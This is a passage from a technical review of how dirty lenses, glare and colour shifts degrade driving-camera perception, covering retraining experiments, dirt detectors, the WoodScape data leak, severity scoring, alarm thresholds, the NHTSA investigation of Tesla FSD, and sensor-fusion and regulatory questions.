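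Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions was 94% of that on familiar ones, though fog remained a serious problem. The ratio overstates robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, because that set includes JPEG compression and coarse pixels, which barely affected the ordinary network.

Choosing the worst level helped less than it appears from the table. Training on all the altered datasets at once raised accuracy on single corruptions by an average of 20.0 points, compared with 20.7 for the selection loop and 23.9 for the loop with an extra input containing the image's frequency spectrum. The loop had a clearer advantage on combined corruptions, where it raised accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 12.0 for training on all the datasets.

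Augmentation can also lower accuracy on clean images. On 110,000 images from Honda, the network was 7.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one before the final clean-only stage and 2.6 points less accurate after it. AugMix lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on the same data. On a smaller Audi dataset, the loop instead raised clean accuracy by about 6 points, with or without the final stage. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own data.

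In a comparison on small everyday pictures, cutout did not protect against noise, blur and similar corruptions. Average error was 56.1% with cutout, 55.6% with ordinary training and 38.3% with AugMix. None of these corruptions hid part of an object, so the result is not evidence against using cutout to train for occlusion.

### Retraining in a simulator

The simulator and Passat studies both used the PerturbationDrive software to find failures, and both also used its alterations for retraining. They share two authors, so they are not fully independent.

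In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, the steering network DAVE-2 drove two new roads in the Udacity simulator with each alteration at five levels. As it drove, a conventional controller that knew the car's true position recorded the correct steering and throttle. The team trained the network on these recordings for a single pass through the data (one epoch), then tested it in simulated weather. Unsteadiness is how much the car wandered in its lane on the roads it completed.

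| Weather | Roads completed, before | Roads completed, after | Unsteadiness, before | Unsteadiness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 4.2% | 3.9% |

Rain is the most informative row because the training alterations included snow and fog but not rain. The paper describes 15 test roads, but its percentages and failure counts fit 14. Assuming 14, the network completed 11 roads in rain after retraining, up from six. The retrained network also completed 11 in clear weather, which suggests that rain no longer added any failures.

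The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the altered images, because the retrained network had also seen two more roads, and it improved in clear weather too. Training a second copy on clean images of the same two roads would have separated the effect of the altered images from that of the extra roads. The increase in unsteadiness is also hard to interpret, because the retrained network completed more of the difficult roads and its average includes them.

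The paper reports its largest gain under a dark sky, from a success rate of 5% to 85%. The 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, the rate implied by the original network's seven failures there.

The study also retrained SegFormer, the pixel-labelling network, on altered images of one more street. Its intersection over union rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. In clear weather it rose from 0.66 to 0.72 according to the table, but to 0.78 according to the text. This comparison doesn't include a control network retrained on clean images either.

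### Retraining for a real street

For the Passat, Lambertenghi and colleagues added one altered copy of each training image, choosing the type and severity of the alteration at random, which roughly doubled the set of 292,000 images. They then alternated between the original and retrained networks on the full 450-metre street, running each network three times per condition.

| Condition | Original network completed | Retrained network completed |
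|---|---|---|
| Clean windscreen, ordinary weather | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

This is the best evidence that training on crude synthetic alterations can help a network cope with real dirt. Across the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 of its runs, while the original completed only 1 of 12. If the networks were equally good and the runs independent, the chance of a split this lopsided would be about 1 in 200,000. Retraining didn't worsen driving in clean conditions, where the car stayed closer to its reference path than before.

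The difference between the networks is more certain than the retrained network's reliability. Three successes in mud are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, and 12 successes across the four conditions are consistent with an average failure rate as high as 22%.

Both networks had also trained on this street. Lambertenghi and colleagues used different seasons for training and testing, and the parked cars changed, but the bends and buildings stayed the same. The retrained network may have learned to recognise this street from fewer cues, which wouldn't help it elsewhere. Its training alterations included synthetic raindrops, sun glare, black splatter and cutout, so it was tested on real versions of conditions it had trained on in synthetic form. The test can't show which alterations mattered. It also couldn't reveal any harm from training on false colours, because the street has no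 traffic lights.

### Newer driving models

The training experiment in *GWMDriveVLA* has better controls but covers neither occlusion nor colour saturation. The team trained a path planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. With this training, blur and darkening lowered the 100-point planning score by an average of 0.38 points, down from 2.20, and the score on clean images barely changed.

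Training on one kind of blur helped with another, motion blur, but did little for JPEG compression or noise. In a matched comparison, the average loss under these three corruptions fell by 0.61 points, almost entirely because the loss under motion blur shrank. These results give little reason to expect such training to help with mud or faded colours.

Later training can also undo part of the gain. After a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving plans, the loss under blur and darkening grew from 0.38 to 0.84 points. Testers should therefore repeat their corruption tests after the last training stage.

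Augmentation with patches or recoloured images could also teach a network to use the camera less. *GWMDriveVLA* measures reliance on the camera by replacing every image with plain grey and recording how far the score falls. If the score falls less after augmented training, the network may have learned to rely on the car's speed and route instead.

### Restoring the image first

Restoration leaves the perception network unchanged and adds another network before it to remove dirt from the image. Park and colleagues tried two restoration networks, DiffUIR and NAFNet, with two pixel-labelling networks. The scores are intersection over union in percent, averaged over clean glass, water, mud and condensation.

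| Pixel-labelling network | No restoration | DiffUIR | NAFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 33.4 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| DINOv2 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 43.6 |

Restoration barely improved the labelling and sometimes made it worse. But both pixel-labelling networks had already been trained on dirty images, so the table measures only what restoration adds to that training. Comparing the two approaches would require training the same network once on clean images and once on dirty ones, then testing the clean-trained version with restoration. The labelling networks might also do better if they were trained on restored images, which can contain unfamiliar artefacts.

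Restoration networks also have to generalise, and training on one dataset can prepare them poorly for another. When Park and colleagues trained NAFNet on SIDL, another set of dirty-lens photographs, the muddy images it restored had roughly five times the squared error of those restored by a version trained on CLP.

Where mud is opaque, a restoration network given a single frame can only fill the gap with something plausible, such as empty road. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) instead repairs the picture using the same camera's last clean frame, without additional training. That frame shows the actual scene, but it goes out of date quickly. At 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres a second, and the frame won't show a child who steps out after the mud lands.

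### Holding back corruption types

A new random seed or a slightly higher severity isn't enough to make a test independent of the training. Tao and colleagues held back routes, seeds and some severities, but the faults in their driving tests were of the same types as in training. It is better to hold back a whole family of alterations, or a different way of producing the same condition. For dirt and colour, a team could divide them like this:

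| Condition | Use in training | Hold back for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mud | rectangles and mud masks from one film | real mud on the production camera |
| Water | blurred ellipses | real drops and condensation |
| Hidden pedestrians | pasted vans | staged scenes in which a dummy emerges |
| Colour saturation | luma blend within the measured range | raw recordings processed with other camera settings |
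| Colour cast | small errors in white balance | tunnels and street lamps |

The team should also check whether the test alterations and the training alterations come from the same software. Aher adapted DRIVE-C's alterations from the ImageNet-C framework, so DRIVE-C isn't an independent test for a network trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions. But DRIVE-C records the settings for each clip, so a tester can see how far they differ from those used in training.

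Test images must also stay out of any later adaptation. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) uses part of the test data to adapt its model to the corruptions before the evaluation. The model's average path-error measure under corruption fell by half, but that doesn't show how it would handle a new type of dirt.

The team should compare the network trained on altered images with a control network trained for the same number of steps on the same extra images, without the alterations. It should then test both networks on roads that neither has seen. If the altered-image network does better only on the corruptions it trained on, the team has evidence of improvement only for those corruptions. Once the team uses results from held-back data to choose a new training recipe, that data becomes part of development, and the final test needs new data.

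## Detecting a degraded camera while driving

Training can help a network cope with some dirt on the camera, but no network can detect a child through opaque mud. A car therefore needs degradation detection, which is software that checks during the drive whether the camera's view is still clear enough. This software is useful only if it reacts early and the car or driver can then do something about the problem.

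### How software finds dirt on a lens

Most published detectors sort a camera's view into four classes: clear, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. Some of the scene is visible through transparent and semi-transparent dirt, but none through opaque dirt. A per-pixel detector gives every pixel one of these labels, like any other pixel-labelling network, except that dirt has no typical shape and even people disagree about where one class ends and the next begins.

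Dividing the image into tiles takes less computation than classifying every pixel. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that estimates how much of each tile is clean and how much is covered by opaque, semi-transparent or transparent dirt. Earlier detectors reported only the highest-scoring class, so they would call a tile clean if it scored 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent, even though more than half the score is for dirt.

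The tile network shares its first layers with the car's object detector, so it adds little computation. The team trained those layers for object detection and pixel labelling, froze them, and then trained the part that detects dirt. Because the shared layers were frozen, this last step couldn't make the object detector worse.

In a simpler test, the network had to name the main class of each tile:

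| True class of the tile | Named correctly | Called clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 91% |
| Transparent | 58% | about 1% |
| Semi-transparent | 70% | about 1% |
| Opaque | 89% | about 1% |

The detector rarely missed dirt, but it often confused the two middle classes. It also mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Labelling a cloud as dirt is a false alarm. Labelling glare as opaque is half right, because a clipped part of the image holds no more information than one covered in mud. Washing the lens won't remove the glare, but the car still shouldn't rely on that part of the image.

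ClearSightNet, an older Nvidia network that Bajpayee describes, sorts degraded image regions by how much the camera can still see. One mask marks areas with no information because of mud, snow or pixels clipped by the sun. The other marks areas where water drops, fog or milder glare reduce visibility. These masks are suited to deciding whether to trust the camera, but deciding whether to wash the lens also requires knowing the cause.

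### The leak in the WoodScape soiling set

Much of this research depends on WoodScape, whose public soiling set has 5,000 labelled images. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames from one camera and scene. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found that the original split put frames from the same run in both the training and test folders. A network could therefore score well by recognising a scene and its dirt from training.

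The set has 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images. If the frames were split at random, a test frame from a run of eight would have a probability of 1 − 0.2⁷, or more than 99.99%, of having at least one of the other seven frames in the training folder, so almost no test image would be new to the network.

Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps all images from each run in the same set, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. On this split, nine pixel-labelling networks reached accuracies of 91.2% to 94.0%, and a larger version of the best one reached 94.5%. The researchers didn't train the same networks on the old split, so their results can't show how much the leak raised earlier scores.

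It compares these results with 87.4% for the tile network, which it describes as using tiles of 4 by 4 pixels. But the tile counts that Das and colleagues published fit a grid of 4 by 4 tiles per image, so each tile was a sixteenth of the picture. The tile network also had far more images, most of them never released. The gap of about 7 points is therefore weak evidence that per-pixel labels are more accurate.

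The labels are also a problem. Beránek and colleagues found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 in which annotators had applied the classes inconsistently. If no image belongs to two groups, that is about half the set. Removing the first two groups from the training data hardly changed the accuracy. But the test labels were unchanged, so a network that labelled a badly annotated test image correctly would have been marked wrong.

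Most of the engineers interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) thought that leaks arise when a team splits its data, and some treat a suspiciously high score as a warning. One suggested using GPS positions to group recordings from the same area. Grouping by location isn't enough for dirty lenses, because one splash can stay on a lens through many streets. A team should also keep all the images with the same splash on one side of the split.

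### From a dirt map to one severity value

A car needs to make a decision from a map of the dirt on its lens, but the share of the image that dirt covers is a poor basis for that decision. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) tested this on video from hundreds of Chinese commercial vehicles in normal service. The video contains 50,458 frames in 522 clips, each with a human rating from 1 to 5 for how badly dirt affected the view. Dirt area alone had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings. Giving opaque dirt more weight than transparent dirt raised this to 0.70, and the final version of the measure reached 0.79.

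That version divides the image into 8 by 8 tiles and calculates

severity = 0.5·C + 0.4·P + 0.1·W

C is the average coverage, with weights of 0 for clean, 0.15 for transparent, 0.5 for semi-transparent and 1 for opaque areas. P is the same average with more weight on tiles near the centre of the image, and W depends mainly on the worst tiles. A thin film of water over 40% of the view gives a C of 0.06, while mud over 10% gives 0.10, even though the water covers four times the area.

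The weights are a choice and may need to differ between cameras. A side camera used to detect cyclists, for example, may need more weight at the bottom of the picture than at the centre. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how often an alarm would be wrong, which depends on the threshold at which the car reacts.

On WoodScape, the same network's severity values had a correlation of 0.99 with the correct ones. This result is less reliable because the study's 1,000 test images may have come from the original leaky test folder, which is the same size, and because the study calculated the correct values with its own formula. The truck videos are a better test because they were not used in training.

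### Tracking dirt over time

Dried mud doesn't change from frame to frame, but a detector's estimate of it does, because the street behind it keeps moving. Smoothing reduces this flicker. The framework updates its estimate S with each new single-frame value N:

Sₜ = (1 − α)·Sₜ₋₁ + α·Nₜ

A small α gives a steady estimate that is slow to respond. A small network chooses α for each frame, between 0.05 and 0.40. On the truck videos, this cut jitter by 51.5% and hardly changed the ranking of the clips, but a fixed α of 0.25 did about as well.

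Smoothing also delays the response to a sudden splash. With α at 0.25, the estimate needs nine frames to cover 90% of a jump, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. With α at 0.05, it needs 45 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres. When the researchers inserted a few frames from another video into a steady clip, the network lowered α slightly, which gave past frames more weight. This is useful during a passing disturbance, but it would delay detection at the start of a real splash. The paper acknowledges that the method can lag when dirt arrives or disappears abruptly.

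Tracking can also help distinguish dirt from things that look like it. On a straight road, a cloud may stay in nearly the same part of the image for a while, but when the car turns, the cloud moves sideways across the image while mud stays in place.

### Does anything watch for colour shifts?

None of these detectors is designed to detect a loss of colour across the whole image. Beránek and colleagues' proposed definitions mention altered colours only as a sign of dirt in one region. If the lens were clean but the saturation setting were faulty, every pixel would still count as clear. Das and colleagues tried random changes of hue and saturation as training augmentation, which trains a dirt detector to ignore such shifts. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, colour shifts hardly raised the perception network's own uncertainty either.

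Carmakers may have private checks for colour, and a basic one would be simple to build. Neighbouring cameras often capture the same piece of road or the same parked car, so software could compare the ratio of red to green in the shared area. If one camera's ratio stays 20% higher than its neighbour's for several minutes, the likely cause is that camera, not the light. This comparison would miss a software update that changes all the cameras alike. To catch that, the car could compare a painted part of its own body that is always in view with a reference colour stored under similar light.

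### What the car can do about it

Cleaning the lens is the only response that removes the problem. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sprays warm water onto the lens, and some designs then blow away the remaining drops. The tank holds a limited amount of water, so false alarms use up water that the car may need later. A wash also tests the diagnosis. If the marked area looks the same afterwards, the cause may be a stubborn insect, a scratch or a cloud, and more spraying won't help.

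The car can also lower its confidence in the camera's output. Uřičář and colleagues argue for limiting only the affected parts rather than switching off every function at the first speck of dirt, since the rest of the picture may be clean. This is difficult because a network can use context from the whole image, so mud in one corner may affect its output elsewhere. Lowering confidence also doesn't help when the network misses an object entirely, so the planning software has to treat a blocked region as unknown rather than as empty road.

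Another sensor, such as lidar, may supply the missing information. If none does, the car can slow down until it can stop within the distance still clearly visible to the camera. With half a second of delay and braking at 8 m/s², its maximum speed is about 78 km/h with a clear view of 40 metres and about 52 km/h with 20 metres.

Stopping altogether is safe only in the right place, and a stop in a live lane can be fatal whatever causes it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that came to rest in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but the company blacked out the account of each crash, so outsiders cannot tell whether a camera problem contributed.

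In a supervised system, the usual response is to warn the driver, who might need two seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 65 mph the car covers 58 metres in that time and another 53 while braking hard. The warning therefore has to come at least 111 metres before a stationary obstacle, or 3.8 seconds at that speed.

### The price of false alarms and of late ones

Dirt is rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the car reacts to single flagged tiles. In the tile test, the network flagged about 9% of clean tiles and 99% of dirty ones. If 1% of tiles were dirty during driving, 10,000 tiles would produce 99 correct flags and 891 false ones. Requiring several tiles to be flagged, or a flag to last several seconds, removes many of the false flags, but each extra second delays the correct ones.

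Where to set the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and L the harm that a timely alarm prevents when the camera really is degraded. An alarm is worthwhile when the probability of degradation exceeds

F / (F + L)

If the harm from missing a degraded camera (L) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F), the car should react when the probability of degradation reaches 1%. But F rises as false alarms repeat, because a driver who has heard many of them may ignore a real warning.

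A false alarm also does more harm with some responses than with others. The system can show a small symbol on the screen when the probability of a degraded camera is low, but it needs much better evidence before braking hard on a motorway. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected slowing, citing a low demonstrated hazard. False braking can still cause harm, but the agency did not find enough danger in that inquiry to go further, as it has over late warnings.

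### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and at the same time it introduced software to detect degraded visibility.

On 28 November 2023 a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian in Arizona. IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news report, names her as Johna Story, 71. She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla has since settled with her family on undisclosed terms.

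NHTSA's documents give the sequence that followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to its degradation detection |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, based on four crashes and covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of nine incidents, covering 3,203,754 vehicles |
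| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answers are due |

The alleged defect narrowed between 2024 and 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents describe a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which makes the warning central and gives less weight to whether the car should have slowed down by itself.

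#### What the agency found

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of its investigation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

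Of the nine incidents, one was fatal and one caused an injury. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine had it been installed. This doesn't mean it would have prevented those three crashes, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In its summary opening the engineering analysis, NHTSA also expressed concern about the updated software. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It was also examining six more recent incidents.

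Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't establish a low crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require the miles FSD drove in glare, fog or dust. In its July letter, the agency asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

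The conditions in the case only partly match the tests in earlier sections. The July letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns light or airborne matter that the vehicle can't clear, and names glare, fog and dust, while noting that wipers may clear ordinary rain. Fog makes colours paler and glare clips pixels, but neither a patch nor a saturation factor reproduces fog or glare. The crashes are therefore evidence about late detection of a poor view, not about how mud or faded colours affect a network.

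#### What the agency wants to know

The July letter is also a useful checklist for anyone who tests degradation detection. For each condition, NHTSA asks Tesla for the time between these events:

1. The fog, dust or glare comes into view.
2. The software recognises it.
3. The software decides whether FSD stays engaged.
4. The driver receives an alert.
5. FSD disengages.

The agency also asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the degradation detector. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections. Making the detector less sensitive to stop false braking may also delay a necessary warning.

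Warnings also have to be noticeable. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency wants to know why. A less noticeable alert makes sense if most alerts are false, but it is a poor choice if drivers are looking elsewhere. The letter lists public statements that could encourage drivers to look away, including one in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

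#### Where the case stands

An engineering analysis is the stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. According to IT之家, the agency's previous engineering analysis of Tesla ended in two recalls. In March 2026, Electrek counted this analysis as the third concurrent federal investigation of FSD. One of the other two concerns traffic violations, such as running red lights, and the other concerns Tesla's crash reporting.

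The case appears to still be open. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as open on 5 December 2026 and mentioned no recall. The publisher labels the article as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the current status.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar or lidar

Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is that different sensors can contradict each other. If the radar detects an obstacle but the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause a crash or needless braking. 试驾备忘录 adds that Tesla fitted its own, more precise radar to some cars, then abandoned it because it made the combined signal noisier.

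The recorded-image tests give this some support, because they suggest a network that combines two sensors badly can do worse than one built for a single sensor. But that is as much a reason to improve the fusion as to remove the sensor.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the network uses data closer to the raw sensor reading than to a finished picture, which could preserve detail that an image signal processor would clip. It can't recover detail that the sensor itself has clipped or that dense dust blocks. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that use the method.

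Car radar uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight doesn't blind it. It also directly measures how fast the distance to a vehicle ahead is shrinking. Lidar emits its own light, so it works at night, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses.

The experimental evidence partly supports using a second sensor. Lidar made up for most of the harm from dirty lenses in the recorded-image tests, but radar didn't stop the RAV4 from hitting the dummy car in AAA's simulated rain. None of these tests covered glare, fog or dust on a real road.

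Radar might have helped most in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, since radar is best at tracking such vehicles. It is less clear whether radar would have helped in the fatal crash. Older car radars often ignore stationary echoes because bridges and signs produce so many of them, and a person standing on a motorway returns a weak echo.

Tesla's own files may hold better evidence. During the first stage, the company gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of cameras alone and has asked for the related tests and messages. The title suggests an argument for radar, but doesn't show whether data supported it. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) relays second-hand reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras. It also quotes Musk, again second-hand,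 as privately conceding that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, while insisting that no good enough radar existed.

On balance, a second type of sensor looks like the safer design for glare, fog and dust, provided the network still works when either sensor fails. To settle the question for Tesla's cars, someone would have to drive the same model through those conditions with both sensors recording, then compare how early each detects the vehicle ahead.

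### What the rules require

Rules on blocked sensors differ by function and by region:

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 | automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over | detect conditions that shorten the sensors' range and compensate, for example by slowing, refusing to start or handing back control |
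| UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024 | assistance with steering and speed under the driver's supervision | detect and respond to failures that affect safe operation, including a blocked sensor |
| US standard FMVSS 127, issued in 2024 | automatic emergency braking | detect malfunctions continuously, including those that a blocked sensor alone causes, and show the driver a warning light |
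| Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grading, introduced in 2020 | a consumer rating, not a law | points for how the car handles a system failure |

As issued, FMVSS 127 applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029. It covers emergency braking, not the whole of a system such as FSD. The United States doesn't approve cars before sale, so NHTSA has to investigate FSD's warnings as a possible defect after the cars are on the road.

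In Europe an authority has to approve the system first. The Netherlands approved FSD under Regulation 171 in April 2026, but Popa reports that the Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't check how the authority judged the system's response to a blocked or dazzled camera.

None of the three regulations specifies what percentage of the lens must be covered before the system raises an alarm. The manufacturer has to choose and justify that threshold, as it does with the acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. An assessor can ask for evidence of how much of the view was blocked when the car reacted, how many seconds the driver then had, and how often the same threshold raised an alarm with a clean lens.
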